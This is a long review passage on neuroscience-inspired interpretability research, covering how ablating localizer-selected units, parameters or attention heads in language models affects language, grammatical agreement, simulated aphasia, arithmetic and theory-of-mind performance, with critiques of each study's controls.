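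Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, used a more direct measure. They trained Llama-2 further on Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, and estimated how much the model's prediction error would change if they set a given parameter to zero. Testing billions of parameters one by one would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

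importance of *θ* ≈ |*g* × *θ*|

Here *θ* is the parameter's value and *g* is the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the parameter changes. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant as the parameter is reduced to zero. They added up the scores over the six languages and zeroed the top 3% of parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity on Arabic rose from 6.8 to about 127,000, while zeroing a random 3% raised it only to 7.9. Performance collapsed in all 30 languages they tested.

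Zhang and colleagues call the top 1% or so of parameters a core linguistic region, but they selected these parameters for the damage that zeroing them would do and then measured that damage. The experiment shows that the damage is concentrated in few parameters and extends to languages not used in the selection. It does not show that the region serves language more than anything else, because they did not check whether the ablation spares any other ability. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* makes the same criticism.

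The region's location strengthens the suspicion about outliers. The two dimensions that did by far the most damage in Llama-2-13B, 2100 and 4743, are the same ones where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. Resetting one of the model's 13 billion parameters, a scaling factor for dimension 2100 in an early layer, raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,000.

Zhang and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the test without removing the two outlier dimensions. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-13B after they removed its most important dimensions from the attention and MLP matrices.

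| Dimensions removed | Outlier dimensions included | Outlier dimensions left intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,218 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 37,344 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 41,841 | 591 |
| 10 | 62,580 | 513,998 |

The outliers explain why removing one dimension is enough to break the model, but not the whole effect, since removing ten other dimensions breaks it just as thoroughly.

A retraining experiment helps show what these parameters do. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of them in Llama-2-7B, which pushed English perplexity into the millions, and then trained the damaged model on Chinese text only. When the zeroed parameters could change, 2,000 samples brought English perplexity back to 14.4, close to its original 14.0. When the researchers kept those parameters at zero, the model relearned Chinese after 200,000 samples, but English perplexity was still above 5,000.

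They conclude that the region encodes competence shared across languages. But 2,000 pieces of Chinese text cannot teach a model English, so its knowledge of English must have survived in the other 99% of parameters, and removing the 1% only made that knowledge unusable. This is what one would expect if the model had lost a fixed setting that all its computations rely on. It is harder to explain if the region stores grammar and vocabulary.

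The same study used a better control for its language-specific regions. To find the Russian region, the researchers took the parameters most important for Russian and discarded any that also ranked high for the other five languages. Zeroing the remaining parameters raised perplexity on Russian from 12.1 to 41.4 and on the closely related Ukrainian from 9.4 to 22.6, but on Italian only from 14.9 to 16.3. Zeroing the Arabic region lowered accuracy on an English exam from 42.5% to 39.3% and on an Arabic exam from 25.6% to 1.5%. The Arabic figure exaggerates the loss because the damaged model had come to favour answer A, and the researchers had left out all the questions for which A was correct. Discarding the shared parameters presumably also discards the outliers, which may be why these ablations are much more selective. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared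 and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) damages both kinds of region and compares the resulting models with brain recordings.

### Simulated aphasia

If an ablation damages a model's language system, the errors might follow a recognizable pattern, as they usually do after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak in short, halting phrases with much of the grammar missing, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that damaging particular components of a model reproduces aphasia types like these.

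Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested that claim more strictly in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They made 2,528 lesions in five models of about a billion parameters, each time zeroing between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check both the lesioned models' output and 6,000 samples of human speech, most from people with aphasia, for symptoms from a clinical checklist.

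The models showed every kind of symptom on the list, but in very different proportions from the human samples. They got stuck in repetition in 43% of their responses, compared with 11% of the human samples. Trouble finding words appeared in 22% of the human samples but only 0.3% of the models' responses. In a smaller set labelled by human experts, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template of a classical syndrome, and none of 255 model samples did. Replacing weights with their mean instead of zero gave much the same results, so the mismatch isn't an artefact of zeroing. Some of the repetition does come from always choosing the most probable next word when generating text.

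Lesions in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect, and in a 7-billion-parameter model no lesion to a single layer produced detectable symptoms. In the experiment by AlKhamissi and colleagues, however, zeroing 163 residual-stream units in Llama-2-7B lowered its score by 21 points. The tests differ, but the kind of damage probably explains part of the gap. A lesion to one layer's weights removes only what that layer would have added, while zeroing a residual-stream unit also erases what every earlier layer added to that unit.

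In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of one layer of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and then asked it to name the pictures in a standard clinical test. They sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning ("moth" for a butterfly) and invented word. For 79.5% of 278 people with aphasia after a stroke, at least one noise setting made the model's counts match the person's in all seven categories.

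The researchers had 4,000 combinations of layer, noise level and share of units to choose from for each person, which makes a match less surprising. But their statistical baselines indicate that the matches depend on how the categories go together, not just on getting each count roughly right. As a control, they restricted the noise to the units that responded most during picture naming. The match was about one percentage point worse than with noise in all units, so the human-like error counts do not depend on picking out special units first.

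*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the question of structure most directly, using a classifier trained on transcripts of people retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier's categories are healthy speech, three groups of aphasia, and "model scrambles", which are stray brackets, loops and other failures that no patient would produce. Human experts classified much of the output from earlier lesion methods as model scrambles.

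The researchers then searched 11 models for attention heads whose removal would make a model's story sound like a given type of aphasia. They ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone, removed more and more until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 0.5, and then put back any that were not needed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. With 101 heads removed, Llama-2-13B-chat began its *Cinderella* with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", though it still answered that it knew the story.

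The Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions involved many of the same heads. In a typical model, 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other one, and the total overlap was three times what chance would give. Heads whose removal made the output more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like as well, with a typical correlation of 0.93. When the researchers gave the damaged models new prompts, the models still made many errors, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the type of aphasia that the lesion was supposed to cause. The search seems to have found heads that matter for producing text in general, plus adjustments that made one particular story resemble one particular disorder.

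These lesions also affected performance outside language tests. On multiple-choice questions about history and world facts, the probability of the correct answer typically fell to about 40% of its former value. This could mean that the heads store or retrieve knowledge, or that the model could no longer process the questions properly. AlKhamissi and colleagues faced the same ambiguity.

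## Whether different rules of grammar use the same units

Every area of the human language network is sensitive to both grammar and word meaning, according to Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev. If a language model has a true counterpart to this network, it should use the same units for many rules of grammar. Comparing sentences with non-words can't test this, because an ordinary sentence follows all the rules at once. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Daria Kryvosheieva, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and Greta Tuckute ran a separate localizer for each of 67 grammatical contrasts and compared the units they found.

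### Number units in an earlier network

Earlier work had found units tied to a single rule in a different kind of network, the LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of an LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether the network still preferred the correct verb in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy".

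Removing one unit cut accuracy from 92% to 48% when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun. Removing another cut accuracy from 87% to 54% when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun. Removing either unit had little effect on short sentences like "the boy greets the guy", where many other units also carried the subject's number. A third unit tracked whether the current word was still inside the phrase that separates the subject from the verb, and was strongly connected to the two number units.

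This is specialization on a very small scale, and it concerns only one rule. Researchers need test sentences for many rules to find out whether such units are also used for others.

### Sixty-seven localizers

To build *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 contrasts in English grammar, in 12 categories, and filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Twenty people judged each sentence pair in a sample, and the majority agreed with the intended answer for 96.4% of the pairs.

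Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran these pairs through seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each contrast, they selected the top 1% of units using AlKhamissi and colleagues' method, but compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. In Gemma-3-4B, that is 870 of 87,040 units. The method uses activity only at the final token, which usually comes after the error, so a selected unit may reflect the error without having helped to detect it.

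To check whether the localizer finds the same units consistently, they first split the 1,000 pairs for each contrast in half and selected units from each half separately. Averaged over the models, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the contrast. Two random sets of this size would share 1%.

A localizer could also give consistent results for uninteresting reasons, such as picking the same few outliers every time. To test this, the researchers took only the grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap between halves dropped to 1.03%. Units that are unusually large or variable, or that respond to the wording of a template, stay that way whatever the labels. If those properties were enough to get a unit selected, the same units should have been selected consistently under the false labels.

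A unit with a large, steady activation that shifts slightly but reliably with grammaticality would still pass this control, so the control only partly answers the outlier objection. The two sentences in a pair can also differ superficially. "Which bikes is John fixing?" ends with a verb, while its ungrammatical partner, "Which is John fixing bikes?", ends with a noun, so a unit could distinguish them by the last word alone.

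Comparisons with other test sentences suggest that the BLiMP templates affect which units the localizer finds. Of the units it found for subject-verb agreement with BLiMP, 18% were also found with SyntaxGym, 10% with a small set of natural sentences, and 6% with a large set based on Wikipedia. All three figures are above chance. But the units found with each half of the Wikipedia set overlapped by 59%, so the localizer works on those sentences and mostly finds different units from those it finds with BLiMP. Much of the consistency within BLiMP therefore seems to come from the kind of sentence it uses rather than from the grammatical rule.

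### Disabling the units for one contrast

To test whether the models depend on these units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them using half of the pairs, set the units to zero, and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units.

The losses varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while the other five lost between 0.76 (DeepSeek) and 5.54, with an average of 3.9. The result also depends on how many units the researchers removed. Removing 0.5% of units caused losses of 5.34 points for selected units and 0.97 for random ones, but removing 5% caused losses of 15.17 and 12.72. Contrasts with more consistent units did not show larger losses, so how consistently the units are identified is a poor guide to how much a model depends on them.

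Mean ablation left a much smaller gap between selected and random units, but this test is less informative than it sounds. It replaced the ablated units' values with a single average over all the units in the model. In five of the seven models, that average was almost exactly zero, so the test nearly repeated the original one. The larger loss from random units probably comes from the other two models, Gemma and GPT2-XL.

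### Which contrasts share units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the unit sets for all 2,211 pairs of contrasts. The table shows the average share of units that a contrast has in common, first with contrasts in the same category and then with those in other categories. The share expected by chance is 1%.

| Category | Ungrammatical example | Same category | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
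| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chairs | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgusts Kayla | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted herself | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Ellipsis | Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew that many waiters find | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Control and raising | There was unable to be a fish escaping | 13.1% | 6.8% |
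| Argument structure | Rose wasn't boasting Mark | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has ever tipped over | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped himself | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Island effects | Which is John fixing bikes? | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broken the unicycle | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew at most six guys | 2.1% | 3.0% |

The three kinds of agreement rank highest in the table. They also share 15% to 23% of their units with each other, compared with 6% to 8% for contrasts that don't involve agreement. The highest overlap, 86%, is between two sets that test the same rule, one by changing the noun ("that chairs") and the other by changing the determiner ("those chair"). This suggests that the units respond to the mismatch and not just to a particular word.

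For most other categories, linguists' groupings predict little about which units respond. Contrasts on quantifiers share very few units with one another, as do contrasts on irregular forms. Each contrast still has consistent units of its own, so the low overlap is not simply a failure of the localizer. The most general unit in any model, found in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 contrasts.

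Some of the difference between categories may come from how BLiMP divides them. The eight sets for determiner-noun agreement are close variations on one rule, some with an added adjective and some with irregular plurals, while the nine contrasts in argument structure range from passives to verbs that can't take an object. A category of near-duplicates would show high overlap even if the model had no general representation of agreement. The sharing between different kinds of agreement is better evidence of one, though it is at most a few points higher than the overlap between subject-verb agreement in BLiMP and in SyntaxGym.

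Units for different rules also tended to be in different parts of the models. When the researchers searched the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks separately, they found units for agreement mostly in the MLP outputs. Units for filler-gap sentences, binding and negative polarity items, which often link distant words, were mostly in the attention outputs. Units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in layers near the end of the models, and those for islands and filler-gap sentences in layers near the beginning.

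### Errors of grammar and odd words

A unit that responds to "that chairs" might respond to any surprising word. To test this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, then checked by hand that only the meaning had changed. Of the units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones, 13.3% were also agreement units.

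The researchers conclude that agreement units mainly capture grammar, because their overlap with units for a change of word is below the 15% to 23% that different kinds of agreement share. But that overlap is well above the 6% to 8% that agreement shares with other kinds of grammar, such as islands and quantifiers. This fits poorly with the idea of a system for grammar alone, but it is compatible with a counterpart of the human language network.

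### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

The same analysis in Russian and Chinese used only Gemma. Units were again consistent between halves of the data, overlapping by an average of 66% in Russian and 82% in Chinese.

In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units with one another and 16% to 19% with other contrasts. The gap is smaller than in English, partly because Russian contrasts share more units in general. In Chinese, contrasts on the number of pronouns shared 32% with each other, but the three agreement categories shared only 0.5% to 2.5% across categories, close to chance. One of these categories concerns classifiers, words that Chinese places between a numeral and a noun. The choice of classifier depends on properties of the thing named, such as its shape or whether it is alive, so it matches the noun's meaning more than its grammatical number. The paper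 says the English pattern replicates in both languages, but the Chinese figures don't support a general agreement system.

Agreement units overlapped by 10% between Russian and English and by 2.2% between Chinese and English. To see whether grammatical similarity could explain these overlaps, the researchers located the units for subject-verb agreement in many more languages. The overlap ranged from zero, for example between Tamil and Breton, to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech.

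The researchers had complete descriptions of the grammar of 57 languages and could score how similar the grammars of each pair were. Across 1,586 pairs, similarity and overlap had a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean they always rise together. Languages with similar grammar often also share vocabulary and an alphabet, and the analysis doesn't separate these influences. Czech and Serbo-Croatian have many related words, so their high overlap need not come from an abstract rule.

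### Neurons for parts of speech

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, studied word classes, which are more basic than rules. They examined whether particular MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B help to predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used unfinished sentences for which the class of the next word was clear, and kept a sentence only if another model completed it ten times with a word of the same class as the original word.

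They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the prediction:

score ≈ *a* × average of *g* at 0.1*a*, 0.2*a*, …, *a*

Here *a* is the neuron's actual activity, and *g* is the rate at which the probability of the predicted word class changes with that activity. Averaging *g* over ten values is less crude than assuming it stays constant down to zero. The researchers then kept the neurons that most often scored highly for each word class, and discarded any whose high scores were spread over the four classes about as expected by chance. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

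Disabling all of them changed the class of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. The effect varied by class:

| Original prediction | Changed without selected neurons | Changed without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The experiment shows that these neurons matter, but not that they are specialized for grammar. Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the output, so disabling them should disrupt many kinds of predictions. A fairer control would disable equally influential neurons with no preference for a word class. The researchers also disabled the whole set at once. To show that nouns and verbs have separate systems, they would have to disable the neurons for one class and find that the model could still handle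 the other. Some of the neurons also belonged to more than one class.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined a narrower rule and found six MLP neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". The six layers that contain them have 86,016 neurons in total. When the researchers removed all of these except the six and four others that are always active, the model's prediction was preserved on most prompts.

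### One grammar module or many

The low overlap between contrasts is evidence against a single grammar module in which the same few units handle different rules. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* also finds little overlap between the circuits for different grammatical tasks. But a model could still have a general signal for grammaticality that is spread across many units.

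Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for such a signal in 25 models. For each model, they averaged the final-layer vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, then took the difference between the two averages. The difference is a direction in the model's vector space, and a sentence counts as grammatical if its vector points that way. A direction fitted to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook worked on 94% of the BLiMP contrasts in the largest Qwen3 model they tested, but on only 13% in the smallest of the 25 models.

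A direction fitted to one rule also worked on unrelated rules. It was hardly less accurate when Li and Kim fitted it to unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, so it does not just track how probable a sentence is. However, "worked" means reliably beating chance by at least five points. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, accuracy on English averaged about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

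This is consistent with the lack of shared units. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates differs between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences by only 0.05 standard deviations. With 1,000 sentences of each kind, a typical coordinate would have a *t* of about 1.1, far too low to stand out to a localizer that ranks units one by one. But if the coordinates vary independently, adding them all together gives a difference of 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2 standard deviations, which separates the two kinds of sentence with little overlap.

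In real models, information about grammaticality seems to be partly concentrated in a few units and partly spread across many. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on ordinary sentences and scrambled or damaged copies of them. The classifier could detect the errors in the BLiMP benchmark using only about ten well-chosen units, but randomly chosen units also carried some of the information.

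In filler-gap sentences such as "what did the waiters find", the word "what" fills the role of the missing object after "find". The BLiMP contrasts in this category share only 13% of their units. But according to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) found a representation that seven such constructions share in one model. The 2025 study searched for directions that affect the model's predictions, so the shared representation did not have to correspond to individual units.

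Evidence that models use one general error signal is weaker. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. They removed the features that responded most to ungrammatical sentences. Removing them usually made those sentences more probable, as expected if the features marked errors, but it often affected grammatical sentences too. Across six models, the features for only one category of violation, in GPT-2, clearly passed all their tests for a specific error detector, and no feature was shared by all categories.

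The comparison with the brain is also indirect, because each voxel in a brain scan covers many neurons. An area that responds to many rules could still contain different neurons for each, so low overlap between the units a model uses for different rules doesn't by itself make the model unlike the human language network.

A more direct test of a shared system would disable the units for one rule and measure performance on the others. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each set only on its own contrast, and they acknowledge that the importance of the shared agreement units still needs a causal test. If those units form a shared system, disabling the ones found with "that chairs" should also impair performance on sentences like "these casseroles disgust Kayla", and do much less harm to performance on sentences that test islands or quantifiers.

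## Localizers for reasoning and for theory of mind

Neuroscientists also have localizers for the multiple demand and theory-of-mind networks, so researchers can try using the same method to study thought as well as language. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted both for language models, but the results were much weaker than those from their language localizer, which had found units whose removal impaired the models' English in all ten models they tested.

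### Hard sums and false beliefs

The arithmetic localizer relies on the multiple demand network's stronger response to hard tasks. For people in the scanner, 18 + 5 counts as hard and 4 + 2 as easy. AlKhamissi and colleagues made both kinds of problem harder for the models, writing 100 hard problems with numbers between 100 and 200, such as 151 + 192, and 100 easy ones with numbers between 1 and 20, such as 7 + 15.

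The theory-of-mind localizer uses the same stories that neuroscientists give to volunteers, ten about false beliefs and ten about false photographs or other outdated records. In one false-belief story, the Garcia family leaves a game at 3–3 because they expect rain to postpone it. The rain stops while they travel, and the game ends 5–3. The reader judges whether the family arrives home believing the score is 5–3. In one control story, books from the early 1900s describe a country's economic success, and then a plague ruins its economy. The reader judges whether novels from the early 1900s show the country as wealthy.

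AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over all the tokens of an item, whereas the language localizer used only the last token. The items also included the correct answer, so a model received an answer such as "343" as input and did not have to generate it.

### Mixed results in ten small models

The researchers zeroed the top 1% of units from each localizer in ten instruction-tuned models. They tested the arithmetic units on MATH, a set of 4,914 competition-style problems with four answer options. In three of the ten models, zeroing the selected units clearly lowered accuracy more than zeroing random ones. Phi-3.5-Mini fell from 40% to 32% without the selected units and did not fall without the random ones. Llama-2-13B and Gemma-1.1-7B each lost about 4 points without the selected units and about 1 without the random ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, zeroing either set lowered accuracy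 by 9 points.

If the selected units resemble the multiple demand network, ablating them should lower scores most on the hardest problems. AlKhamissi and colleagues report this pattern in the same three models, but the scores for the five difficulty levels provide little support for it. Phi lost 14 points on the easiest level and under 5 on the hardest. Gemma's losses show no trend with difficulty. Llama-2-13B comes closest, with a small gain on the easiest level and losses on the other four, but it scored 29% before the ablation, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Low starting scores also left little room for a larger loss on hard problems.

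For theory of mind, they used ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object while another character is present or away. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to two-option questions for the four models in which the selected units mattered more and for two in which they did not.

| Model | False belief, intact | Selected units zeroed | Random units zeroed | True belief, intact | Selected units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
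|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 68.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 86.4 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 60.1 |

In the first four models, performance on false beliefs dropped by 14 to 16 points while performance on true beliefs hardly changed. Part of this apparently selective drop could have a simpler explanation, a bias towards naming the object's current location. Phi seems to show a stronger form of this bias. After either ablation, it was nearly always right about true beliefs and usually wrong about false ones, as it would be if it mostly named the current location. In Phi, ablating random units was enough to cause this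 pattern.

The random scores are also averages of only three draws. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) shows how unreliable three draws can be. Removing three random attention heads from a model, one at a time, lowered its score on maths word problems by 1.2 points, raised it by 1.8 and lowered it by 45.4. One draw like the last lowers an average of three by about 15 points, roughly the drop that ablating the selected units caused on false beliefs in the first four models.

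### Larger models and a second control

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Yassine Jamaa, Badr AlKhamissi, Satrajit Ghosh and Martin Schrimpf repeated the experiment on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, of which 11 were language models and 5 were vision-language models. They zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%, with 15 random draws for each model. They also required the models to write the letter of the correct answer, whereas the earlier study had only compared the probabilities of the options.

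Each ability had three tests. The theory-of-mind tests were ToMi, a set of longer stories, and a set of conversations that characters join and leave. The reasoning tests were MATH and two tests with images. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones.

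Jamaa and colleagues chose the bottom units for having the lowest *t*-values, although they call them the least activated. A strongly negative *t* in the arithmetic localizer means that a unit is more active for easy sums than for hard ones, and such a unit may well contribute to arithmetic. As the paper writes the formula, it also compares raw activity rather than distance from zero, so a unit that goes from −1 on easy sums to −2 on hard ones would land near the bottom even though hard sums move it further from zero. The MATH result shows that a high *t* is a poor guide to which units the model needs, but it does not show that units indifferent to arithmetic matter most.

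Comparing the two localizers gives stronger evidence against separate systems for the two abilities. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the arithmetic units lowered scores more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. Separate systems should produce the opposite result. However, the researchers did not check whether the models could still handle ordinary language, so the arithmetic units may just be more important for reading a question or giving an answer in the right format.

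### Too few stories

Ten stories per condition are enough to find the theory-of-mind network in a person, but a model has far more units to choose from than a brain has voxels in a search zone. Take a unit whose average activity is 0.8 standard deviations higher for false beliefs than for false photographs. With *n* stories of each kind, its expected score is about

*t* = 0.8 × √(*n*/2)

This gives 8.8 for the 240 items in the language localizer but only 1.8 for ten stories. Even if no unit in the model had any real preference, the top 1% would score above about 2.6 with ten stories, so many units would outrank this one by chance. The arithmetic localizer has 100 items per condition and so avoids this problem, but it did no better in the larger models.

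*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more stories would help. The researchers used GPT-5 to write 100 items for each condition, 1,400 in all, based on stories from earlier brain studies. Besides false beliefs, the items covered economic games, moral judgment, and the intentions behind what people say. The researchers measured each unit's activity at the last token before the answer, and the selected units usually showed the same preference on items not used to select them. As a control, they zeroed the units whose *t* was closest to zero, which is a better choice than those with the most negative *t*.

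Across 20 models, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on theory-of-mind tests only slightly more than removing the control units did. The estimated total loss was 0.25 in log-odds, and the difference from the control was 0.06. For a model that gets about half the questions right, that is a loss of about 6 points, which is only 1.5 points more than the loss from removing the control units. The difference came mainly from the stories about beliefs and economic games.

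Removing the units also lowered scores on pragmatics tests, which measure how well a model infers what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that models use some of the same machinery to understand minds and speakers. But they could not show that the units matter more for pragmatics than for general language tasks. Removing the units also did similar damage to entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what has happened to objects in a text, so the shared machinery may have little to do with minds.

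### What the photograph stories cancel out

A contrast can also fail because its control condition uses the mechanism researchers are looking for. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports evidence of this in Qwen2.5-14B. In the paper's belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on one street and then either sees it move or doesn't. In the matching photograph stories, someone photographs the truck before or after it moves. A third set uses Python code, where `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` is modified, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

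The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from one version of an item into another and measured how far the model's answer shifted. One group of heads, in the middle to later layers, signalled whether the belief, photograph or copied list was out of date. Later heads then retrieved the old or the new value. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects of changing whether the information was out of date correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code.

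They then chose 22 of the heads that signal outdated beliefs and pushed their outputs in the direction that distinguishes outdated from current information. On belief stories, the direction taken from photographs moved the score gap between the two answers by 23.2 relative to random directions of equal size, compared with 20.9 for the direction taken from beliefs and 15.6 for the one from code. When the researchers shuffled the directions among the heads, the effect was within 1 of zero. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On photographs, for example, the code direction had 23% of the effect of the photograph direction.

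If models use largely the same heads for false-belief and false-photograph stories, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they use for false beliefs. This contrast works in people because part of their theory-of-mind network responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional circuits in models that serve only beliefs. They tested two models, using stories with a simple structure built from three templates.

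### Narrow sums, coarse units or no separate units

The arithmetic contrast also has a weakness, because three-digit numbers differ from one- and two-digit numbers in length and in how often they occur in text. A unit can therefore respond differently to the two conditions without doing any arithmetic. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. Since the multiple demand network responds to difficulty across many tasks, a localizer for models could keep only the units that respond more strongly to the hard version of several tasks.

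Averaging over tokens probably makes the localizer less sensitive too. If a unit responds to a false belief only at the last of 100 tokens, that response gets a hundredth of the weight in the average, and differences in the wording of the stories can easily hide it. But Tsvilodub and colleagues did not average, and still found only a small effect.

Jamaa and colleagues also note that they recorded activity only at the output of each layer. Abilities that look mixed there might be separate in attention heads or MLP neurons. Han and colleagues did separate several kinds of reasoning by selecting MLP neurons with a different method, so models probably have some specialization of this kind.

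Theory of mind may still be the least distinct of these abilities. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applies all three localizers to one model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue. The selected units' preference, measured in standard deviations, was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for hard arithmetic and 0.15 for false beliefs. At 0.15, a randomly chosen false-belief story would activate a unit more than a control story only about 54% of the time.

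### Searching the weights

Other researchers have looked for these abilities in a model's parameters. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, ran models on false-belief problems and estimated how sensitive the error was to each parameter *θ*:

sensitivity of *θ* ≈ average of *g*²

Here *g* is the gradient for one problem. The researchers excluded parameters that were also important for ordinary text, then replaced the most sensitive remaining ones with the average value in the same weight matrix. Changing a few thousandths of a percent of the weights lowered Llama-3-8B's average score from 61.7% to 49.0%, while perplexity rose only from 6.1 to 7.5. Changing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. For each model, the researchers report results for whichever number of changed weights did the most damage, which exaggerates the typical loss.

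Altering Qwen2-7B lowered its score on a control story, in which someone tells the character the truth, from 87.5% to 52.5%. Its scores on the two kinds of false-belief story barely changed, from 50% to 52.5% and from 27.5% to 25%, so the damage was not specific to false beliefs. The altered models were also worse at repeating a text word for word, and most did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

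Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how these models encode word positions. The changed weights disturb the heads' usual attention to the first token, the same fixed pattern that Sun and colleagues linked to massive activations. In Jamba, which encodes position differently, the method found no weights whose change lowered theory-of-mind scores. The random control shows that the chosen weights are important, but the other tests suggest that they are important for reading in general.

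The results for mathematics are cleaner. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) scored each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input, added up over many problems. They took the top-scoring weights for maths and removed any that also scored highly for reading comprehension or general knowledge. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, zeroing the remaining weights nearly eliminated the models' ability to solve maths word problems. Doing so harmed reading and general knowledge about as much as zeroing the same number of random weights. Without this filtering, zeroing the top maths weights ruined the other abilities too.

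This is better evidence of separation than either localizer has produced, but the tests require different kinds of answer. The models had to write out a solution to each maths problem, while the reading and knowledge tests are multiple-choice. A model that could no longer write solutions in the expected format would score badly in maths even if it could still do the mathematics. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports that removing a single attention head cut one model's maths score from 60.4% to 2.6%, but leaves open whether the model lost mathematical ability or only the ability to write solutions in the expected format.

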